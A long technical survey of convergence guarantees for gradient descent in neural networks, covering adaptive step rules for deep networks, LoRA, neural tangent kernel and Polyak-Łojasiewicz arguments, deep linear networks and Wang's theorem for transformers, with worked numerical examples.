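ηₜ = 1 / (ρ (1 + √f(wₜ)) (1 + ‖wₜ‖ + ‖wₜ‖² + … + ‖wₜ‖²ᴸ⁻²))

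with ρ = 2²ᴸ⁺³c_J c_x² m c³ᴸL⁵. This rule keeps the steps short, because the gradient norm grows at most like √f(w) times ‖w‖^(L−1) and the denominator grows faster. With two layers, no step is longer than 1/1,024. The higher powers of the step length are then smaller than the square. Each of the 2L − 1 correction terms is at most ηₜ‖∇f(wₜ)‖²/(2L), so

f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ f(wₜ) − (ηₜ/2L) ‖∇f(wₜ)‖²

This is Armijo's condition with c = 1/(2L). Every smaller step size also satisfies it. A backtracking search with c at most 1/(2L) therefore accepts either its first trial value or a step size more than half as large as this one, without the user needing to know ρ.

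Wang's earlier polynomial condition covers more architectures but leaves the degree of the polynomial unspecified, so it does not give a rate.

### Why the rate is 1/T^(1/L)

Let S be the sum of the first T step sizes. Adding up the guaranteed drops gives

min ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2L f(w₀) / S

so the rate depends on how fast S grows. If the weights grow, the steps shrink, but shorter steps also slow the growth of the weights. The balance between the two can be worked out as follows:

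1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the weights travel at most √(2L f(w₀) S) in total, so ‖w‖ grows at most like √S.
2. For large weights, the step size is of order 1/‖w‖²ᴸ⁻², so it is at least of order 1/Sᴸ⁻¹.
3. Each step therefore increases S by at least a constant times 1/Sᴸ⁻¹, which means that it increases Sᴸ by at least a fixed amount.
4. After T steps, Sᴸ is at least of order T, and S is at least of order T^(1/L).

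The smallest squared gradient norm is therefore at most a constant times 1/T^(1/L). Mu and Klabjan reach the same rate by a longer induction on the power ‖w‖²ᴸ⁻², which grows at most like T^((L−1)/L). If the polynomial in the smoothness condition has any other degree N, the same argument gives 1/T^(2/(N+2)), so a lower degree gives a faster rate. N = 0 gives the standard rate of 1/T.

For a network with L layers, reducing the bound on the squared gradient norm by a factor of ten takes 10ᴸ times as many steps, which is 100 times for two layers, 10,000 for four and 100 million for eight.

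If the weight norm never exceeds some R, the step sizes have a positive lower bound and S grows in proportion to T. The rate is then 1/T at every depth, although the constant grows quickly with depth. Mu and Klabjan state this as a corollary for a constant step size calculated from R. The step rule above achieves the same rate without requiring R in advance. Weight decay would guarantee that such an R exists, because it makes every sublevel set bounded.

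### The size of the steps

The table shows the step size for a network of width 512 with a loss of 1 and all other constants equal to 1.

| Layers | Weight norm 1 | Weight norm 10 | Weight norm 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁴² |

With a step size of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, gradient descent in standard single-precision arithmetic would usually leave the weights unchanged. A weight of 0.01 changes only if the update exceeds about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the gradient with respect to that weight would have to be above one million.

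The bound on the number of steps is correspondingly large. Suppose training starts at weight norm 10 and loss 1, and the target is a gradient norm of 0.01. With its constants filled in, the argument for the rate guarantees that training reaches this target within about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ steps for two layers and 10³¹ for four.

For the two-weight network, where the true curvature is known, the rule gives η ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ at (5, 5), which is more than 100,000 times smaller than the classical limit of 0.027. From that point, gradient descent under this rule needs about 150,000 steps to bring the gradient norm down to 0.01. Backtracking with a first trial value of 0.1 reached a minimum from the same start in one step.

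Much of the gap comes from measuring every layer by the norm of all the weights. A random 512 × 512 matrix stretches a vector by at most about one eleventh of the matrix's norm. In a four-layer network, the leading term contains six factors of the weight norm, and replacing each with this smaller number would reduce the term by a factor of about two million. Bounds based on the largest stretch of each layer would be much tighter, but proving them would require tracking each layer's growth separately.

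Replacing ReLU with a close smooth approximation makes the steps even smaller. The function log(1 + eᵏᶻ)/k has c₃ = k/4, and ρ contains the factor c³ᴸ. For k = 100 and four layers, this factor is 25¹², about 6 × 10¹⁶. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that their approach leaves training with ReLU largely unexplained.

### What a small gradient guarantees

The theorem bounds the smallest gradient seen so far. The loss never rises under the step rule, but it may stay far above its minimum. With tanh activations, for example, the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, whatever the data. A run that starts near this point has a small gradient before the network has learned anything.

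The gradient can also vanish because the weights grow without limit, as in logistic regression on separable data. Mu and Klabjan consider it a strength that their analysis covers such runs, since many earlier proofs apply only to weights that stay near their starting values. But the theorem does not distinguish these runs from ones that converge to a finite stationary point.

For definable losses, the KL argument applies as it does for backtracking, so the weights either converge to a single stationary point or tend to infinity.

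### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Mu and Klabjan tested the form of the step rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. They trained fully connected networks with 512 neurons per hidden layer and GELU activations for 100 epochs. Since the theoretical constant is far too small to use, they replaced it with one that they could tune:

ηₜ = α‖w₀‖²ᴸ⁻² / ((1 + √f(wₜ)) (1 + ‖wₜ‖ + … + ‖wₜ‖²ᴸ⁻²)), with α = 0.75

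The adaptive rule converged faster and more stably than constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1, which were chosen by briefly training a two-layer network at a series of increasing step sizes.

The experiment does not test the theorem itself, because it used minibatches of 512 images and cross-entropy with ten classes, while the theorem covers full-batch training with a single output. According to the paper, the theorem should extend to several outputs, but that case is left for later because the notation becomes much more complicated.

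The tuned steps are also too long for the descent guarantee. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the adaptive rule starts with a step size just under 0.3 if the initial weight norm is large. This is at least 14 orders of magnitude above the theoretical value for four layers at weight norm 10.

The results support starting with long steps and shortening them as the weights grow. According to the paper, the long early steps move the weights quickly out of a flat region around the start. However, the initial step size was about three times the largest constant step size, and the paper does not compare the rule with line search or an ordinary decaying schedule. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the decay alone, not from its link to the weight norm.

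### Whether depth must slow the rate

Mu and Klabjan leave open whether the exponent 1/L reflects a real limit or only their method of proof. To study depth without changing the number of weights, they built networks in which all layers share one matrix. The first layer uses the whole 512 × 3,072 matrix, and the later layers use fixed parts of it. The proof also covers these networks, because taking part of a matrix cannot increase its norm.

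Training was generally slower with more layers. The eight-layer network was the slowest, although its adaptive step size was larger than the others' for much of the run. The two-layer network was an exception, because its loss fell quickly but then levelled off above the others'. When training continued to 1,000 epochs, its weight norm kept growing long after the loss had settled. The paper concludes that the slowdown with depth is fundamental, at least for the broad class of models its proof covers.

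This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. In the theorem, depth slows training because the weights grow, the curvature rises and the steps shrink. But the eight-layer network was slow even though its steps were longer. In the paper's tests on ordinary networks, deeper networks also spent longer on a plateau at the start, where the landscape is flat.

Gradient descent can slow down severely with depth when it starts where the loss is nearly flat. This can happen in deep networks because the product of many random weights is usually tiny, which makes the gradient tiny too. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) studied chains of linear layers with one weight each. He proved that for common random starts and targets of the opposite sign to the initial output, gradient descent needs a number of steps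 exponential in the depth to bring the loss near its minimum. With standard initialisation, this holds with overwhelming probability, even for step sizes that grow exponentially with depth. In experiments with 25 × 25 matrices, Shamir found signs that the number of steps also grows exponentially for some initialisations.

This concerns the loss, not the gradient, so it does not prove that the exponent 1/L is necessary. For example, in a chain of 20 weights all equal to ½, with a target output of 1, the loss is almost ½ but the gradient norm is only about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. A run started there already meets most tolerances for the gradient norm before its first step.

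Depth can affect the gradient's long-run rate only if the weights are unbounded, since bounded weights give a rate of 1/T. Even then, the rate need not be slow. For example, with the cross-entropy loss log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂⋯w_L)) and equal positive weights, each step under the step rule increases the product of the weights by an amount proportional to exp(−w₁w₂⋯w_L). The product therefore grows like log T, and the squared gradient norm falls like 1/T² at every depth, apart from logarithmic factors.

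The rate is slower if the loss approaches its infimum slowly. Suppose the weights move straight outwards and the gap between the loss and its infimum shrinks like ‖w‖⁻ᵖ. Under the step rule, the squared gradient norm then falls like 1/T^((2p+2)/(2L+p)). With p = 2, the exponent is 1 for two layers, 0.6 for four and ⅓ for eight. As p tends to zero, the exponent approaches 1/L. Depth would therefore slow this rule on such a path, but a method that takes longer steps where the true curvature allows might avoid the slowdown.

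As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a network and dataset on which gradient descent provably needs this long. Lower bounds are incomplete even for simpler conditions. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Stochastic (L0, L1)-Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier lower bounds for nonconvex (L0, L1)-smooth losses covered only specific algorithms. Mu and Klabjan suggest that their rate, if it is the best possible, might help explain why Adam often trains networks faster than gradient descent. They also ask whether the constants must depend on width, since the standard bound for a globally Lipschitz gradient does not.

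### Low-rank adaptation

The proof builds on earlier work by the same authors on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes a trained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. B and A multiply each other like the weights of the two-weight network, so the gradient with respect to them generally has no global Lipschitz constant, even if the gradient with respect to the full matrix has one.

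In *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025), Mu and Klabjan assumed only that the loss is bounded below and that its gradient with respect to the full matrix has a Lipschitz constant β of at least 1. They used the step size

η = min { 1, 1 / (4√2 β(‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + G)) }

where G is the norm of the gradient with respect to the full matrix. They showed that ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. The step sizes then shrink no faster than 1/t and their sum grows at least like log T, so the smallest squared gradient norm falls at least as fast as 1/log T. If A and B stay bounded, the rate is 1/T.

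Wang, Liu and Lui (2026), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation*, improved the rate from 1/log T to 1/√T without changing the method. The earlier proof bounded the growth of the weights separately at each step. The new proof sums over all the steps before applying the descent inequality, which shows that ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² grows at most like √T. Reducing the bound to a tenth of its value at 1,000 steps takes 10³⁰ steps at the old rate and 100,000 at the new one. The theorem for deep networks gives the same 1/√T rate for two layers.

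Both results require a globally Lipschitz gradient with respect to the full matrices. Mu and Klabjan extend theirs to several adapted matrices, but the gradient must then be Lipschitz in all of them together. In a language model, adapted matrices in successive layers multiply each other, so this assumption fails in general. It holds for logistic regression on fixed image features, one of their test cases.

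In that test, the norm of the adapters was still growing after 1,000 epochs, although the loss had settled early. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, with adapters in its convolution layers, the norm stopped growing. The experiments also included fine-tuning TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Tuned step sizes based on the adapter norm or the gradient helped when the adapters started small. When the adapters started larger, their norm changed so little relative to its size that the step size was almost constant, and the advantage mostly disappeared. All these runs used minibatches, which the theorem does not cover.

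With stochastic gradients, the expected loss can become infinite after one step. Wang, Liu and Lui constructed an example with one weight in each factor, both equal to x, and the loss ½x⁴. The sampled gradient with respect to the product x² is x² + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance 1 but an infinite third moment. A step of size η multiplies x by 1 − η(x² + ξ), so the new loss contains ξ⁴ and has an infinite expected value for every positive η chosen before the noise is drawn. Rare, extreme samples cause this, so a typical run may still behave well. With minibatches from a finite dataset, the noise at any given weights is bounded, so this example cannot occur.

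They avoid the problem by fixing the length of each step and taking its direction from a running average of past gradients. Their method brings the expected gradient norm below ε using on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples. In their experiments, it trained faster than the adaptive rules of Mu and Klabjan except on TinyLlama with adapters that started large, where the methods performed similarly.

For a deep network with L layers, the descent lemma contains powers of the step length up to 2L. A similar proof for plain stochastic gradient descent would have to control the noise up to the same power, which is 16 for eight layers.

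## Proofs that keep the weights in a bounded region

Mu and Klabjan's rate of 1/T^(1/L) improves to 1/T if the weights stay bounded. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality can by itself guarantee that they do. If it holds on a large enough ball around the starting weights, gradient descent drives the loss to its minimum without the weights leaving the ball, so the curvature outside the ball does not matter.

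### The path-length argument

Let f₀ be the starting loss, and suppose that the minimum loss is zero. Suppose also that on a ball of radius R around the start, the gradient has Lipschitz constant β and satisfies

‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ f(w)

This is the KL inequality with ψ(s) = √(2s/μ). For η ≤ 1/β, the earlier bound on the drop in rescaled height therefore holds as long as the run is inside the ball:

√(2f(wₜ)/μ) − √(2f(wₜ₊₁)/μ) ≥ ½ ‖wₜ₊₁ − wₜ‖

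Summing the step lengths shows that the weights travel at most √(8f₀/μ). If R is larger than this, the weights never leave the ball. They cannot leave partway through a step either, because the same bound holds for every shorter step from the same point. The constants β and μ therefore only have to hold inside the ball. Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ, and the weights converge to a point where the loss is zero.

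The argument proves that the ball contains a minimiser, rather than assuming that one exists. It therefore cannot apply to problems where no finite weights attain the infimum, such as those with the polynomial targets of Kranz and colleagues.

On the two-weight network with loss f = ½(uv − 1)², the squared gradient norm is 2(u² + v²)f, so the PL inequality holds on a ball with μ equal to the smallest value of u² + v² there. For a ball of radius 1.5 around the starting point (3, 0), where the loss is ½, the smallest weight norm is 1.5. This gives μ = 2.25 and a path length of at most 1.33, so the iterates stay in the ball. The gradient's Lipschitz constant on the ball, β, is about 21.2, so the proof covers every step size η up to 0.047. Gradient descent ends near (3.02, 0.33) after travelling about 0.33. Liang and Montúfar's formula allows step sizes up to 0.42 from this start, nine times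 as large.

With the best choice of R, the argument works on this network whenever u² + v² > 8|uv − 1|, that is, when the weights are large compared with the error. At (5, 5), the left side is 50 and the right side is 192, so the argument fails, although gradient descent with a small step size still converges.

### Where μ comes from

For squared loss, the constant μ has a concrete meaning. Let r be the vector of errors on all the training examples, so that f = ½‖r‖², and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per example. The gradient is Jᵀr, and therefore

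‖∇f‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ 2λ f

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. This matrix is the tangent kernel. Its entry for two examples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them. So μ can be the smallest value that λ takes on the ball. If the loss is a mean over n examples instead of a sum, μ is λ/n.

When λ is positive, every pattern of errors has some small change of the weights that corrects it to first order. This requires at least as many weights as outputs to fit. It also requires that no two examples have the same input, because their rows in J would then be equal.

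The proofs below differ mainly in how they keep λ away from zero.

### Very wide networks

Width can keep λ almost constant during training. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

p(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ σ(bⱼᵀx)

with random inner weights bⱼ, outer weights aⱼ fixed at 1 or −1, and a smooth activation σ. Each entry of the tangent kernel is an average over the neurons, so for large m it is close to its expected value. The second derivatives of the output, however, shrink like 1/√m. Moving the weights a distance R therefore changes J by at most CR/√m, where C depends on the data and the activation.

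Now require the smallest singular value of J to stay above half its starting value √λ. This gives μ = λ/4, so the weights travel at most √(32f₀/λ). That distance is short enough if

m > 128 C² f₀ / λ²

With C = 1 and f₀ = 1, the width must exceed 12,800 when λ = 0.1 and 1.28 million when λ = 0.01. Both f₀ and C² typically grow in proportion to the number of examples. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel does not grow with m, so neither does β, and the step size can stay the same as the network gets wider.

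Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays fixed during training in the infinite-width limit. Proofs for finite networks soon followed. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) credits Simon Du and colleagues with proving geometric convergence to zero loss for two-layer ReLU networks, and then for deep networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. ReLU's kinks cause little trouble in these proofs because each neuron's weights change so little that few neurons switch on or off.

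These early theorems required very wide networks. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) lists results from 2019 that require a width polynomial in the number of examples n, or in n and the depth. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites a result from Cao and Gu that requires a width of order n⁷, which is 10²¹ neurons for 1,000 examples. In 2020, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced the requirement to more than n² weights in total, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples. For classification, a width that grows as a power of log n can suffice, but the deep-network result of this kind assumes that the classes are separated by a margin.

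More recently, *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) explicitly states the standard requirement as a width of order 1/λ² with a constant step size, consistent with the calculation above. A lemma in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) requires only a width of order n/λ₁, up to logarithmic factors, for a randomly initialized deep network, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel built from the first layer's outputs.

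*Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) gives a condition with explicit constants for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. The kernel keeps at least half of its guaranteed smallest eigenvalue λ₀ if, among other conditions, the width is at least about 634 · K²Λ‖r₀‖²/λ₀³. Here K bounds how fast each neuron's gradient can change, Λ is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, and r₀ is the vector of starting errors. With λ₀ = 0.1 and the other quantities equal to 1, the required width is about 634,000 neurons.

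According to *Label-NTK Alignments*, the guaranteed rate is also typically quite slow and does not match the fast convergence seen in experiments. The bound assumes that all the error lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, but much of the actual error may lie along directions that gradient descent corrects quickly.

### The objection that features barely change

The bound on the path length does not grow with m, but the movement is spread over m neurons. If a million neurons together move a distance of 10, a typical neuron moves about 0.01, while its starting weights are of order 1. After training, the hidden layer computes almost the same features as at random initialisation, and the network behaves like a linear model in those features. Wang therefore regards these proofs as a local description of training that leaves out meaningful feature learning.

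The two-weight network shows the same effect. To fit the example, the second weight has to rise to 0.33 if training starts at (3, 0), but only to 0.033 if it starts at (30, 0), in which case the first weight hardly changes. Larger weights increase μ, which makes the proof easier and the movement smaller.

Mean-field proofs allow features to change. They treat the neurons as particles and follow the distribution of their weights, which can move far even as the number of neurons tends to infinity. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* notes that this approach gives global convergence for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More, with a Convergence Framework* (Wang and Gu, 2025) cites a 2025 proof by Zixiang Chen and colleagues that combines feature learning with global convergence, also in an infinite-width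 limit.

*From Sublinear to Linear* proves geometric convergence for finite networks in regions where the tangent kernel is stable. But it assumes that the run stays in such a region, which the path-length argument is meant to prove. Fox and colleagues likewise treat the PL inequality as a reasonable local model of some network losses.

### Fixed width and linearly independent inputs

A wide network is not the only way to make μ large compared with f₀. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, keeps the width and depth fixed. His criterion asks for a ball of radius r around the start on which

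4f₀ < r²α

where α is the smallest value of ‖∇f‖²/f on the ball. Since α = 2μ, the condition is r > √(2f₀/μ). This is half the path length derived above, and it is the bound for gradient flow. Gradient descent can come close to it by taking shorter steps. On the two-weight network, the condition on the start then weakens from u² + v² > 8|uv − 1| to u² + v² > 4|uv − 1|.

The step size must satisfy

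η ≤ min { r/(G√p) , 2ε/(Hp) }

where p is the number of weights, G is the largest first partial derivative on the ball, H is the largest second partial derivative on a ball of twice the radius, and ε is any positive number below 1 − √(4f₀/(r²α)). With a million weights, H = 1 and ε = ½, this means η ≤ 10⁻⁶. The factor p comes from bounding the curvature by p times the largest entry of the Hessian. The true curvature can be much lower, so a bound based on β directly could allow far longer steps.

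Chatterjee then constructs an initialization that meets the criterion. The network has one output, squared loss and smooth, strictly increasing activations that are zero at zero. The biases and the first-layer weights start at zero, the weights in the other hidden layers start positive, and the last-layer weights all start at or above a large constant. If the input vectors are linearly independent, gradient flow and gradient descent with a small enough step size both converge to zero loss.

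The proof uses only the gradient with respect to the first layer. For an input x, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight from input feature s to neuron k is xₛqₖ, where qₖ is a sum of products of the later weights and the slopes of the activations. Because these weights are positive, the products cannot cancel. So qₖ grows in proportion to A, and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel grows at least as fast as A². The output starts at zero for every input, so the starting loss does not depend on A, and a large enough A satisfies the criterion. The simplest case is the two-weight network started at (3, 0), where the last layer's weight is 3 and the first layer's is 0.

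Linear independence is the restrictive assumption because it requires at least as many input features as examples. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images with 3,072 features each, so it doesn't qualify. When the assumption holds, even one hidden neuron can fit every example exactly. Chatterjee makes no claim for the usual case of many more examples than features. He describes the proof as close in spirit to the work on networks whose weights barely move.

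For a standard random initialization, the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of success. The proof requires every weight after the first layer to fall in the same positive interval, and the probability of this is exponentially small in the number of those weights.

In small synthetic tests, Chatterjee compared the constructed positive start with random ones, training networks with two hidden layers of five neurons for 4,000 steps with η = 0.001. From the positive start, the loss fell geometrically over several orders of magnitude, while random starts did not reliably reach zero. With ten neurons per layer, random starts did better but were sometimes still noticeably slower than the positive start.

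### Stochastic gradients in the same region

Noise can push the weights out of the ball. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition*, extend Chatterjee's result by assuming that the variance of the sampled gradient is at most σf for some constant σ, so the noise fades with the loss f. This is plausible when the network can fit every example, because the individual gradients all vanish at a perfect fit.

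If the starting loss is small enough, the run stays in the ball with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen δ > 0. On those runs, the loss falls geometrically and the weights converge to a global minimum. In the notation used here, the step size must satisfy

η ≤ min { 1/(2μ) , μ/(2β(2β + σ)) }

Even without noise, the second term is only μ/(4β²), which is smaller than 1/β by a factor of 4β/μ.

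The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded away from zero in an outer shell of the ball. This fails on the two-weight network because its minima form unbounded curves. If the region enclosed by the shell contains a minimum, the shell does too. The same problem arises for any network whose valley of minima leaves the ball. An and Lu verify the assumption for Chatterjee's networks only on a restricted set of weights, which they call somewhat artificial, and they do not prove that training stays in that set.

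They also claim that if the noise does not fade and the step sizes shrink like 1/t, or somewhat more slowly, the run leaves the ball with probability one. This is false as stated. Their construction rotates every noise vector to point the same way, so the noise no longer averages to zero, and even then the run can stay inside. For example, with the loss ½x² and noise of size 1 with a fixed sign, each step moves x part of the way towards 1 or −1, so a run from x = 1 never leaves a ball of radius 10. For unbiased noise that does not fade, how likely the run is to stay inside remains an open question, because the bounds on the chance of leaving at each step no longer have a finite sum.

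### Deep linear networks

Chatterjee's theorem covers deep linear networks, as An and Lu point out, because the identity function is smooth, increasing and zero at zero. But the theorem's initialization is very unbalanced, with a first layer of zeros and a large last layer. The proof for balanced initializations is different, and in it μ comes from the product of the layers.

Let W be the product of L square weight matrices, Φ the target matrix and ½‖W − Φ‖² the loss, with the Frobenius norm. If the layers are strongly balanced, the singular values of each layer are the L-th roots of those of W. The gradient with respect to one layer is the error W − Φ multiplied by the other L − 1 layers, so adding up over the layers gives

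μ = L s^(2−2/L)

where s is the smallest singular value of W. Now suppose that ‖W − Φ‖ is initially smaller than the smallest singular value of Φ by a margin c. The loss never rises, so the margin persists, and s never falls below c. This keeps μ at or above L c^(2−2/L).

Finite steps disturb the balance, but a small enough step size keeps the layers nearly balanced for the entire run. With the layers numbered from the output, the first-order changes in WᵢᵀWᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ cancel, so their difference changes by at most η²‖∇f‖² per step. By the descent lemma, these changes add up to at most 2ηf₀ over the whole run, which is 0.002 when η = 0.001 and f₀ = 1. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used these ideas in a 2018 convergence proof for deep linear networks.

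A chain with one weight per layer gives a simple explicit bound on the step size η. If all the weights start at the same value between 0 and 1 and the target is 1, they stay equal, and for any η up to 1/L they rise steadily to 1 without overshooting. This bound is half the classical limit of 2/L at the minimum, where the sharpness is L.

Gradient descent can still be slow with a safe step size. If every weight starts at ½, the initial μ is 0.06 for four layers and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for twenty. With η = 1/L, bringing the loss below 0.01 takes nine steps for four layers and about 290,000 for twenty. The margin condition also rules out starting at W = 0, because the distance to Φ is then at least the smallest singular value of Φ.

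Imbalance between the weights can also give a lower bound on μ. On the two-weight network, μ = u² + v² is at least |u² − v²|, which hardly changes during training with small steps. Starting from (3, 0), this keeps μ above 8.9, compared with 2.25 from the ball. But imbalance also raises the curvature, so the steps have to be shorter. Steps can be longer when the weights are balanced, but then μ is bounded below only if the product uv is not too close to zero.

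*A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) studies linear models with two weight matrices. It proves geometric convergence when a quantity computed from the starting matrices is positive, and gives conditions that ensure this for common random initialisations, including Gaussian, Xavier and He. It also derives an upper bound on the local curvature that changes during training. The paper concludes that the landscape becomes more benign as training proceeds, so it proposes a step size that adapts to the local curvature.

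### Wang's theorem for general architectures

Wang's theorem (June 2026) covers far more architectures than the results above, including transformers that normalise the input of each block. It does not require that every layer be very wide, that the initialisation be special, or that the inputs be linearly independent. However, it guarantees only a small gradient, not a global minimum.

The first ingredient is polynomial smoothness, the curvature bound that Wang proved for these transformers. For two weight vectors, the bound is a polynomial with positive coefficients in the norms of the weight matrices, taking for each matrix the larger of its norms in the two vectors.

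Suppose two functions have sizes bounded by polynomials A and A′ and rates of change bounded by polynomials B and B′. Then:

- their sum changes at a rate of at most B + B′;
- their product changes at a rate of at most AB′ + A′B;
- their composition changes at a rate of at most B(A′)·B′, where B(A′) means that A′ replaces the norms in B.

All three are also polynomials, and the same calculation works for the derivatives, so it is enough to check each building block once. The exponential function would fail the check, but softmax passes because it and its derivatives are bounded.

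The second ingredient keeps the run bounded without a fixed PL constant. Let w⋆ be a stationary point. The local dissipative condition requires a number ρ such that

∇f(w)ᵀ(w − w⋆) ≥ −ρ‖∇f(w)‖²

at every w in a ball around w⋆ where the gradient norm exceeds a chosen tolerance ε. A gradient step may move away from w⋆, but only by a limited amount:

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² + η(2ρ + η)‖∇f(wₜ)‖²

Now take η at most 1 and at most (2 − δ)/β, for some δ between 0 and 2. By the descent lemma, the sum of η‖∇f(wₜ)‖² over the run is at most 2f₀/δ. The weights therefore stay within a distance R of w⋆, where

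R² = ‖w₀ − w⋆‖² + max { (4ρ + 2)/δ , 0 } · f₀

The constant β comes from inserting ‖w⋆‖ + R plus the largest gradient norm on the ball into the curvature polynomial, layer by layer.

The theorem applies to squared loss with inputs drawn from a continuous distribution. It states that, with probability one over the inputs, gradient descent from almost every start drives the gradient norm to ε or below. The step size can be any value in the permitted range except for finitely many, and the blocks of the network may need an arbitrarily small rescaling before training. Until the gradient norm reaches ε, each step multiplies the loss by at most

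1 − η(1 − ηβ/2) · 2λₜ/N

where N is the number of examples and λₜ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at step t.

### What the dissipative condition adds

Every continuously differentiable loss satisfies this condition. Wang uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to prove that ρ = R/ε always works on a ball of radius R. Substituting this value into the formula for R gives a quadratic equation, which always has a positive solution. For small ε, the solution is about 4f₀/(δε). With f₀ = 1, δ = 1, ε = 0.01 and a start at distance 10 from w⋆, the radius is about 400. If the loss is convex near w⋆, ρ can be zero, and the radius falls to about 10.1.

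The distance bound from the section on line search is as good as the one given by the default value of ρ. With δ/2 in place of c, the weights travel at most 2f₀/(δε), or 200 in the example, before the gradient norm reaches ε. This bound requires only a locally Lipschitz gradient and a loss that is never negative. So for any such loss and any tolerance ε, some constant step size brings the gradient norm down to ε. The dissipative condition helps only when the loss near w⋆ permits a much smaller ρ.

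The theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because the permitted step size depends on the norm of w⋆, its distance from the starting point, and ρ, none of which is known before training. Wang gives a second version that avoids w⋆ and covers only the first C/η steps, for a chosen C. The weights move at most √(2Cf₀/δ) during those steps, so the starting point alone determines the region. Choosing C = 2f₀/(δε²) gives enough steps to reach the tolerance ε, and the bound on the distance is again 2f₀/(δε).

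### Why almost every start works, and what that leaves open

The most original part of the proof shows that λₜ is positive at every step. The determinant of the tangent kernel is analytic when the activations are, as with tanh and GELU. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of probability zero, so a single example with a positive determinant shows that almost all weights and inputs have one. The finitely many excluded step sizes are those at which the update could map a region of starting weights into the set where the determinant is zero.

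However, λₜ can be positive at every step and still tend to zero. This happens in a model with one weight w, output w³ and target −1. Its loss is ½(w³ + 1)², and its tangent kernel is 9w⁴, which is positive except at w = 0. From w = 1 with η = 0.05, gradient descent moves slowly towards zero. After 1,000 steps, the kernel is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the loss is still about ½, although the minimum at w = −1 has zero loss. The exceptional set is the single point w = 0, but gradient descent with small steps converges to it from every positive start. This model is too small to satisfy Wang's width condition, but the proof does not rule out the same behaviour in larger models.

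Wang acknowledges that the factor may shrink during training and that the loss may then fall only at a polynomial rate. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside the exceptional set is a global minimum, but notes that gradient descent may still approach a stationary point inside the set.

A small gradient alone therefore says little about the loss. When the gradient norm reaches ε, the PL inequality gives

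f ≤ Nε²/(2λₜ)

With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.05 if λₜ = 1, but 50,000 if λₜ is one millionth. Computing λₜ at the end of a run could prove that the loss is low, but the matrix can be large because it has one row for each output on each example.

Two nearly identical inputs can also make λₜ small, because they give nearly identical rows in J. Wang and Gu show that a smaller minimum distance between inputs can slow training. When they fine-tuned language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the models reached a given loss sooner on subsets of examples chosen to be far from one another than on random subsets. The larger model did as well on two benchmarks when trained on 10,000 such examples as when trained on the full set of 20,000. These results agree with the theory, but other effects of more varied data could also explain them.

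Wang assumes a continuous data distribution, which rules out exact duplicates. Text does not strictly satisfy this assumption because its tokens come from a finite vocabulary. If the same prompt appears twice with different answers, a perfect fit is impossible.

### The width condition and the size of the steps

Wang's sufficient condition for the determinant to be positive is that the last feed-forward block has more than Nd hidden neurons, where N is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of each input and output. For 50,000 images with 3,072 features, this is about 154 million neurons. The other layers can be narrow, unlike in the proofs for very wide networks.

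Wang notes that the condition may not be sharp, and the proof works under a weaker one. It uses only N of the hidden neurons to give the outputs on the N examples full rank, and the same neurons serve all d output dimensions. A width of N is therefore enough, or 50,000 for the images. For a model trained on millions of examples, a width of N is still far larger than that of a typical layer.

Wang also estimates the step size for Xavier initialisation, a standard random start. Let b be the largest value, over all the weight matrices, of the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. Under further assumptions, including a stationary point whose norm is comparable to that of the starting weights, R is of order √(bL) and the permitted step size is at least of order

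1/(1 + √(bL))^q

for some exponent q. The largest width does not appear, so widening one layer need not shorten the steps.

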